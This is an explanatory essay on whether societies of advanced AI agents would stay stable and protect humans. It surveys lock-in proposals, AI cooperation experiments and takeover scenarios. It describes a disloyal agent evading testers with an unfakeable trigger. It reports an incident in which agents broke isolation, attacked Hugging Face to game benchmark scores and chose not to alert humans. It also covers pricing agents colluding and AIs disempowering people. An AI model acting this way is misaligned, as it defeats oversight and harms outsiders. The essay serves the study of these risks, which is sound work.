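Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution make difficult decisions by starting fresh copies of the original minds and telling them only what they need to know. Different copies could hear the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know something was wrong. The institution could also frequently reset agents in routine jobs. Agents that couldn't be reset would have supervisors who could block anything catastrophic. These supervisors would know less about the work, so they would have had less opportunity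 to drift.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it began with uncontested military and economic power, it could build enough loyal agents to watch everybody else. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and overthrow solid. They are less sure about preventing drift, because they can't identify and exclude every possible source of it. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation.

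That argument is more detailed than earlier ones. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls the blog's own case for such stability "pretty hand-wavy". But most of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* concerns AI of roughly human ability, and part of it depends on the agents not improving. Testers can understand an agent that is no more capable than they are, and an institution can keep it that way by never upgrading its AI. The institution then avoids the problem of Vingean reflection, but it never has a smarter successor. For institutions that do want smarter agents, Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each one only slightly more capable than its testers and having several of them check each decision.

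A disloyal agent might also wait for a signal that its testers can't fake. For example, it could behave well until someone showed it the factors of a huge number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. To counter this, the institution could closely supervise any agent that received an input no test could have included, or read the agent's internal computations for signs of such a plan.

This argument relies on a dominant institution, which a society with no authority above its members would lack. Finnveden and colleagues think values might become stable even without one if no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died of old age, and AI was easy to align and equally good at gaining power whatever its final goals.

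### Preserving a mistake

A society that kept its values might also keep an error forever. *What is lock-in?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's term "desired dystopia" for a world that people want because they are misguided, and that falls far short of what they could have achieved.

A society's founders might care about knowledge and tell their successors to prove as many theorems as possible. A thousand years later, the asteroid belt could be full of machines proving trivial theorems about very large numbers. If one agent realised that the founders would have hated this and proposed a change, the inspectors would mistake the proposal for the drift they are supposed to stop, and reset the agent. They would do the same to any other agent that objected, so the society would go on failing by its founders' standards.

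Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution that feared drift enough could forbid philosophical inquiry altogether. Even incoherent values might then last indefinitely, because nobody would be allowed to find the incoherence. They think it might be better for the institution to resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as votes or moral reflection.

However, a procedure that can correct mistakes can also introduce them. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of approving a harmful change in each generation, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 generations is again only 0.37. A later reform might reverse the harmful change, unless that change also abolished the procedure. The risk would be lower if reflection led all sufficiently thoughtful agents to similar conclusions. Finnveden and colleagues allow for this possibility, which would mean that only institutions that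 refused to reflect could keep very different values.

### Selection among copies

Even if every agent copied its values perfectly, the society's values could change because some agents made more copies than others. This could happen without any agent wanting or noticing it. Suppose one agent in a thousand belongs to a type that grows 1 per cent faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of this type to the others starts at 1 to 999 and is multiplied by 1.01 each generation. The two groups are equal when 1.01^*n* = 999, which gives *n* = ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 generations. The faster type makes up 13 per cent of the population after 500 generations and 95 per cent after 1,000.

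Starting with fewer of the faster type doesn't delay this by much. A type that begins as one agent in a million reaches half the population in about 1,400 generations. Drift can produce such types, because in a society of a million agents, each with the three copies described above, about three agents would still lose their original values every generation. If one of them multiplied faster as a result, and its line didn't die out early by bad luck, its descendants could eventually take over.

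Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems. He takes three conditions for selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet all three. He expects selection to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, a company's AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that follows "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and attract more imitators.

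Hendrycks is mainly worried about humans, but the same reasoning applies among agents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, which reduces human control. In an agent society, a type of agent that was hard to interpret might similarly escape the inspections that kept the others honest. Selection could also be very fast. Hendrycks imagines agents being modified hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at a thousand generations an hour, 700 generations would take 42 minutes.

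If the three conditions hold, selection will happen, but selfish types won't necessarily win. In a society that traded only with agents that kept their promises, honest types might grow faster. The society could also weaken the conditions. Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction can almost eliminate the copying mistakes that produce variation in biology, although agents would still differ in what they had learned. And if agents with different goals were equally good at gaining power, their goals would make little difference to how fast they spread. An agent that loved poetry could build factories first and write poems later, though it would still fall behind if it wanted some of the poems now.

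The agents could also agree to limit reproduction. Hendrycks grants that unprecedented global and economic coordination could thwart natural selection. If every agent were allowed exactly one successor, for instance, no type could increase its share of the population by making more copies. Enforcement could be much looser than for doomsday weapons. Inspectors would have hundreds of generations to notice the faster type's 1 per cent advantage, and could cancel it by shutting down 1 per cent of that type's agents each generation.

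Under a limit on copies, types of agent could still spread in other ways, such as by persuading other agents to change their values. Inspection would also favour types that were good at hiding copies. And the agents would first have to agree on a limit, although each would gain by making an extra copy while all of them shared the harm from crowding, as with the water in the lake.

### Whether agents would choose to improve themselves

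Many accounts of AI risk assume that agents able to build more capable versions of themselves would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, that being smarter helps with almost any goal. But Salib argues that a more capable successor with different goals would threaten its maker, just as superhuman AI could threaten humans. An agent that understood this might decline to build one.

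Whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: improving itself, recognising the danger, or aligning the improved system. If it can already align that system when it learns to improve itself, it has no reason to hold back. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the danger, then self-improvement, then alignment. Nearly everyone can understand the danger, only a few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall at about human level if the AIs can influence it. If alignment turns out to be easier than self-improvement, AIs won't pause, but humans will probably be able to solve alignment too.

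Each agent might still improve itself because it expected the others to. Salib suggests that this may be a stag hunt, a game with one equilibrium in which everyone holds back and another in which nobody does. Suppose agents A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both improve. If only one improves, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that B will hold back too. Salib thinks AIs could reach the better equilibrium more easily than humans because they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first.

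Critics object that an agent could improve itself in some ways with little risk to its values, such as by running on faster chips, gathering more data, or making copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib answers that a mind running at a much higher speed might develop new priorities, and that humans would have a good chance of noticing an AI building a chip factory. The risk of being noticed would not restrain a society of superhuman agents that already ran its own factories.

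An agent in danger may also have less to lose by handing over to a successor whose values might differ from its own. If it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a rival's attack as it is, it may prefer a successor that would certainly survive and has a 60 per cent chance of sharing its values. If only some agents hold back from improving themselves, those that care least about keeping their values will improve first and may soon outgrow the others.

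Salib's argument also gives agents no reason to hold back from building successors once they can align them. Superhuman agents might learn to do this quickly, or might have learned before they became superhuman.

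## What present populations of AI agents have done

Researchers can't observe superhuman agents sharing a resource such as a lake, but since 2024 they have put groups of existing AI agents into similar situations. If greater capability removes most causes of internal failure, groups of stronger models should already govern themselves better than groups of weaker ones. They do in some experiments but do worse in others, and the outcome seems to depend a lot on who trained the models and how the researchers set up the task.

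### Twelve months of fishing

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If they take 12 each, the 40 tons they leave grow back only to 80. Once the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can catch anything more. A group succeeds if the stock lasts twelve months.

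Two other versions replaced the fish with pasture and clean river water but kept the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models 15 times each. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 8 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the weaker models never succeeded, and several used up the resource in the first month.

Capability helped, much as optimists would expect. Piatti and colleagues blame most failures on agents that couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Models better at forming beliefs about the other agents also sustained their stocks for longer. Conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Groups also lasted longer when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did as it did.

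The norms were fairly fragile, though. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 8 in 15 to 5 in 15, and the average total catch fell by nearly half. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Cooperation over ten generations

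Agents in a lasting society would also have to pass on their norms. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied this with a giving game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a generous agent can be rewarded only by later partners who see its record.

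In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, AI agents play a game in which they can give units to one another. After twelve rounds, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. An agent that gives nothing keeps its units while generous agents give theirs away, so selection could easily have favoured giving little. Yet groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, such as checking how a partner's own partners had treated others. When agents could also spend units to punish one another, only the Claude groups benefited.

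GPT-4o came first in GovSim but last in this game, where its agents became steadily less trusting. One possible reason is that agents could talk to each other in GovSim, while in this game they saw only one another's records. Groups of agents using the same model also developed differently from run to run, depending partly on the strategies their first generation wrote. Two societies of identical agents might therefore end up with quite different norms.

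### When more reasoning meant less cooperation

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. These models were much better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning models were also better at cooperating.

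In the main game, each of four players either keeps its points or puts them into a shared pot. The pot doubles and the four players split it equally. A player gets back only half of each point it puts in, but if all four contribute, each doubles its points. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 single-round trials.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
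|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes) | 99 | 93 |

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. With fifteen steps, it contributed only a third of the time.

A selfish player should keep its points in a single round, so o1 was arguably playing well. But the same habit lowered earnings in repeated play. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, whose contributions fell as the rounds went on. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent could gain by reasoning more like o1, but a group in which every agent did so earned much less.

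In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also let agents choose their institution. At the start of each of 15 rounds, seven agents each chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a pot that grew by 60 per cent. Punishing another agent cost 1 token and took 3 from the target.

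The older models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average. Agents running o1-mini contributed about 5, and 69 per cent of their choices were free-riding, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. But reasoning didn't have the same effect in every model. o3-mini contributed 9 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11 at medium and 13 at high.

The high-effort agents still earned only about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Their contributions alone should have brought them about 47, so they probably lost the difference through punishment. GPT-4o agents contributed only slightly more but almost never punished, and they earned 48. A group can therefore use enforcement and end up worse off than it would with no institution at all.

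### What newer models do

By 2026, researchers had enough models to compare them by developer as well as by reasoning style. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier arming example.

The models were similarly good at games of pure coordination, in which everyone gains by making matching choices. But in games where cooperating means giving up some of one's own payoff, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time on average in single-round experiments. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation between models than their size, generation or ability to reason.

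Cooperation also changed in different directions over time. It rose from 8 to 57 per cent over four generations of Google's Flash models. Among OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Anthropic's larger models also cooperated more than its smaller ones. So greater capability went with more cooperation within some product lines, but it was a poor predictor of cooperation across the industry.

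If both players know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish a betrayal in it, so a selfish player will betray. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so a selfish player will betray in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but Claude may just not reason backward from the last round. If so, a more capable version might cooperate less.

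Agents in these games have a selfish reason not to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that reason. They gave ten agents tasks that required pieces of information held by other agents, and instructed all of them to maximise the group's total revenue. There was no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender kept its own copy. Agents that always asked for the pieces they needed and always sent the pieces others asked for could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

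Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. General capability had almost no correlation with results across the eight models tested, though this is a small sample.

To find out why o3 did so badly, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent, mainly because it didn't share information. A small bonus for sending information helped models like o3, while models that were willing to share but disorganised did better with explicit step-by-step rules.

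Two other experiments from 2026 had similarly mixed results. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, eleven models managed a shared resource and took tests of the reasoning involved. GPT-4o and o3 reasoned well and kept the resource going for a long time. Others, including o4-mini, had nearly perfect scores on several of the tests but ran the resource down sooner. *The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma each agent could see. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. The larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round in both cases.

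The same model can look cooperative in one experiment and uncooperative in another, as o3 did. The most plausible explanation is that capability affects whether a group is able to cooperate, but its members' willingness to do so depends largely on their training and instructions. The weak models in GovSim couldn't work out a sustainable catch. The o3 agents could already do everything the task required, and a small bonus changed their behaviour more than a better understanding of the task could have. This explanation is incomplete, because reasoning itself made several models less generous, and nobody has separated the effects of longer reasoning from those of the training that produces it.

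### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) probably reports the most relevant experiment for a society that must govern itself. The experiment extends GovSim by letting the five agents make laws. An agent writes a law as a short program, software tests it and shows the others what it would do, and the agents vote. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between members or expel a member.

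Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. In the abundant version, the lake can supply 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35. In the scarcest version, the lake can supply 28, which is enough for four agents. Rehm ran eight models from four developers five times each, so every row of the table covers 40 runs. A run counts as a success if the group lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expelled members.

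| Lake | Arrangement | Successes in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | No laws | 21 |
| Abundant | Laws by majority vote | 30 |
| Scarce | No laws | 0 |
| Scarce | Laws by majority vote | 1 |
| Scarce | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 |
| Scarce | One agent can pass laws alone | 6 |
| Scarce | Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 11 |

Self-government seemed to help when there was enough for everyone, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. It had almost no effect under scarcity. An intermediate version, in which the supply shrank to slightly less than the group needed, produced 2 successes in 40 with or without laws.

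The agents proposed expelling members but rarely approved it. About 17 per cent of all proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview, and only 1.6 per cent of those passed. Self-interest was part of the reason. One of Alibaba's Qwen models voted for its own expulsion rules 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 per cent of the time when the preview named the author.

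Presentation mattered at least as much. In a controlled test, Rehm had models vote repeatedly on the same expulsion law. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named who would be expelled, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in some later crisis. In another test, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' support for their own removal from 2.5 per cent to 91 per cent. When votes depend this much on wording, whoever writes the ballot can manipulate the result.

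Extended reasoning helped here, unlike in Li and Shirado's games. It led agents to propose and pass more expulsions, and all eleven successes involved a smaller group. When groups had a treasury, ten of the eleven successful ones kept all five members, because the agents voted to share out the reserve instead of expelling anyone. This suggests that stored wealth can let a society avoid decisions it makes badly. These results can't show whether models have improved since the first GovSim experiments in 2024, because the rules differ too much.

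### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 a far larger group formed without any researcher planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw, but the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages for others.

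On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't complete, and most were looking for clues about how the scoring worked. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the records.

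A division of labour appeared within a day. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more of its computing budget left than the founder had. The founder gave it a file of notes. The newcomer decided to delegate, and split the work into projects that eventually involved hundreds of agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, starting near 20 per cent and falling to about 5 as other coordinators emerged. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it. Nobody had appointed this coordinator, and agents mostly followed its requests by choice, so they seem to have been closer to a society than to a team.

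They also developed rules for sharing tools and files. Each shared item had an owner. An agent could call HOLD to make others wait, VETO a plan, or tell others to STOP. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was away. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to upload it, because only the owner was supposed to change the file. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed. The owner thanked it after returning.

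At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day, though one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons included rules made by the users themselves, but these agents' rules were tested for only a few days.

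### Sacrifice, shared error and silence

Agents gave away useful discoveries even when they had nothing to gain, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some even ran experiments that could crash them and end any chance of completing their own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The reluctant agent apparently gave in.

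The volunteers' behavior looks very different from that of the voters in Rehm's fishery, who rarely accepted their own removal. But many of the volunteers believed they were already certain to fail, so they thought they were giving up very little. An agent that had proposed one of the risky experiments backed out when its turn came to run it, because it judged the danger to its score too great.

The group also shared a mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out answers that would have earned them passing scores, but they didn't rely on these answers because a published paper had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents, nearly all running the same model, therefore spent days trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI never ran. As with the reactor inspectors, greater numbers did not correct a shared error.

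METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human. None of them tried to. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some reported to the message board instead. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One refused to take part for that reason, but another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

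The group's own rules occasionally restrained it. One agent proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, an attempt to trick a person, and the first agent dropped it. Such restraint was rare, and the agents that showed it were otherwise breaking into other people's systems. Despite its organisation, the group harmed outsiders.

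### How far to trust the account

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than people could read in that time. They estimate their data include just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board. Some conversations took place elsewhere, many transcripts have gaps, and OpenAI removed some details before publication. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

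The investigators also had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, so its summaries may make them seem more impressive or better coordinated than they were. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators. The counts of messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of the agents' behaviour.

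Nearly all the other participants ran on the same OpenAI research model. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which might explain much of their readiness to help, but METR did not investigate this. The incident can't show whether agents from several developers, with different training, would have organised themselves as quickly.

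### From these groups to superhuman ones

Today's models vary so much in their willingness to cooperate that the experiments are a poor guide to how willing superhuman agents would be. The experiments are better evidence that willingness does not automatically increase with capability, since o3 shared less than o3-mini when agents lost nothing by sharing.

An optimist can reply that today's reasoning models see when a selfish choice would benefit them but don't yet go on to design an institution that would remove the benefit. Rehm's results give this some support, since extended reasoning helped agents pass the laws they needed. Most of the games also gave agents no way to make binding commitments or read one another's code, and the case for peace among superhuman agents relies heavily on those abilities. Failures in those games are therefore weak evidence about what agents could do with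 such abilities.

The July incident is stronger evidence about how quickly agents can organise themselves. Agents well below superhuman level took less than a week to set up a division of labour, a system of ownership and a way to prove identity, with no one organising them. Superhuman agents could presumably do this at least as fast, so a society of them is unlikely to fail merely because its members can't get organised.

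But the agents in the incident had little reason to compete. One agent's pass didn't lower another's score, and a discovery was just as useful to the agent that made it after the others had copied it. If only the first agent to pass had received credit, each would have had a reason to hide what it knew, mislead the others and ignore their vetoes. The incident doesn't show how these agents would have behaved under that rule.

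## Whether a well-ordered agent society would protect humans

The agents in the July 2026 incident were well organised and still broke into an outside company's systems. A society of superhuman agents could likewise avoid every internal failure while harming humans, who aren't members of it. We need a further premise to conclude that humans would be safe, such as that some of the agents care about humans, profit from trading with them, or take orders from them.

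### Many superhuman agents or one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, that humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity therefore has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if one system defeats all the others, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

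If each of a hundred systems has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99 per cent. But this assumes that the systems turn out aligned or misaligned independently. If all hundred descend from one base model, they might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the chance that at least one is aligned would then be 10 per cent.

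The argument also depends on how many allies humans need. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein refer to a "critical mass" but don't say how large it is. If humans need twenty allies out of a hundred, the chance of getting them is about 0.2 per cent, much lower than the chance that a single system is aligned. A large population makes the proportion of aligned systems predictable, which helps humans only if that proportion is high enough.

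Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the systems fought one another for a long time. They therefore think a society that avoided internal war would be better for humans, provided some of its members were aligned. They also suspect a single winner is fairly likely. In their basic model, the leading system wins if it can prepare an attack before a rival has caught up and built a defence. If the rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build its defence, the leader must have its attack ready within 18 days.

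AI researcher Beren Millidge compares the same two outcomes in a 2026 essay, calling them AI monotheism and AI polytheism. People have only one chance to align a single dominant AI, but if there are many, they can learn from the first system's faults and do better with the next. If defence is at least as easy as attack and enough of the systems are aligned, the aligned ones could contain a rogue system, much as human societies contain criminals.

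Millidge also describes how competition could erode this protection. Suppose that agents which reinvest everything grow by 10 per cent a year, while friendly agents give a twentieth of their output to humans and grow by 9.5 per cent. If friendly agents start with 90 per cent of the society's resources, their share falls to half after about 480 years. Humans still get richer during this time, because the gifts they receive grow by 9.5 per cent a year, but the other agents could eventually become strong enough to take what humans have.

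### Can weaker parties rely on voluntary exchange?

Another argument doesn't require any agent to care about humans. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter on cooperation with AI, proposes extending the rules of voluntary exchange to AI systems instead of trying to give one system the right values. If every participant is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in keeping rules that let it benefit from the others' work. The chapter's model is the US Constitution, which sets institutions against one another so that none has to be trustworthy.

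Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a weaker party can gain from trade even if the stronger one is better at everything. Suppose an agent can make 100 chips or 100 repairs in an hour, and a human can make 1 chip or 10 repairs in a day. The agent gives up one chip for each repair it makes. If it pays the human half a chip per repair instead, it saves half a chip each time, and the human earns 5 chips a day instead of 1.

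Critics reply that orangutans haven't shared in the enormous gains humans have made from voluntary exchange with one another. Orangutans can do things humans can't, yet they take no part in human markets, and humans have taken much of their forest. The critics expect superhuman agents to treat humans the same way. Even if the agents did trade with humans, they could offer deals that humans would accept and later regret. To screen out such deals, someone would have to know what is good for humans, which is a large part of the alignment problem that voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

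A defender of the Foresight book could answer that nobody ever gave orangutans enforceable rights, whereas humans can set up the rules before superhuman agents exist. That difference is real, but the rules would have to survive after humans became the weaker party. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) describes the Foresight book as very optimistic about how cooperative AI systems would be.

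Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that a stronger group may do better by taking the weaker group's land than by buying its labour. The post quotes a remark about "$77 of sunlight", a figure from Yudkowsky, who compared the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth with $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. That fraction is tiny, but a superintelligence could probably produce more with it than humans can.

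Suppose the land that feeds one person for a day would earn an agent 20 if covered with solar panels, and the person's labour is worth 1 to the agent. A person who owns the land can rent it out for 20 and live well, as long as food is available somewhere. A person who owns nothing earns 1 and can't afford to eat, even though there are still gains from trade.

The cost of war also doesn't guarantee humans much. Suppose the agents would defeat humanity with probability 0.999 and lose only 0.0001 of the disputed resources by fighting. Fearon's bargaining range then implies that they would reject any settlement that left humans more than about 0.1 per cent of those resources. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies bargaining theory only to AI systems of roughly human power. He excludes much stronger ones because the theory isn't useful for conflicts as lopsided as humans stepping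 on ant-hills.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation among agents can itself harm humans. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration with two simple learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They usually learned to charge prices between those two levels, and their extra profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of what a perfect cartel would have gained. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

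Abada and Lambin (2023) found that similar programs can also reach high prices because they haven't explored enough alternatives, in which case better learners might compete harder. But in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on the language model GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. Customers pay more when sellers cooperate in this way, as German drivers did at the petrol stations.

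The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme case in 2021, called the production web. Companies replace their managers with AI systems one at a time, because the companies that do outperform the rest. The automated companies increasingly buy from and sell to each other. Their human directors get rich and gradually lose track of what the companies are doing. The companies keep expanding production until they have used up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines don't. All of this can happen without any company attacking anyone or breaking a contract.

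*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why institutions that serve people now might stop doing so. People have some control through voting and consumer choice, but the paper argues that their labour protects them more. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. If AI systems do the work, most people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and a state that doesn't need human soldiers or officials can ignore its citizens more safely.

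Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, perhaps on state payments, but no longer decide much. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. A peaceful society of superhuman agents could produce either outcome. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment, and that nobody has a plausible concrete plan that would.

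Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out human resistance, such as strikes, political movements or conflicts, that might slow or reverse it. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, and people might prevent a society of superhuman agents from forming at all. But a strike would accomplish much less once the agents ran the power stations and the police.

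Agents that are good at governing themselves could be harder for humans to resist. Goldstein describes how AI systems might first go on strike at the companies that employ them, then fund shared research and make collective decisions, and later set up police forces to protect AIs from hostile humans and other AIs. Those forces might eventually be able to hold off a small state. Each step helps the agents solve their own collective problems but also increases their power over outsiders.

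### Property and contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to give AIs a reason to keep humans around by letting them own property, make contracts and sue for damage, as companies can. They argue that under present law, humans and AIs with conflicting goals would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does best to permanently disempower or destroy the other. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades, and both would lose future profits if they went to war.

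Suppose trade with humans is worth 3 a year to the agents, and each year it has a 95 per cent chance of continuing for another. The total expected value of the trade is 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60. If the agents could gain 40 by seizing everything humans own, they would do better to keep trading.

But the value of this trade may fall as agents improve. If it drops to 1 a year, its total value is 20, and seizure is worth more. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein imagine AIs that still want to employ humans, for instance to maintain data centres. Superhuman agents could build machines for that. Humans who foresaw the change would also have a reason to attack early, just as A attacked before B's data centre was running.

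Property rights might protect humans even if their labour were worthless. If agents hold their own property under the same law as humans, each might avoid robbing humans because doing so could make its own property less secure. But humans have often respected property within a group while taking it from outsiders, as European settlers did in the Americas. Agents that could reliably identify one another would find it particularly easy to adopt a rule that protected only agents.

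Peaceful trade could also leave humans with a very small share of wealth. If AIs start with 1 per cent of all wealth and theirs grows by 30 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 5 per cent, AIs would own half of the total after about 22 years and 99 per cent after about 43. Humans would be richer in absolute terms, but they might not be able to outbid agents for land.

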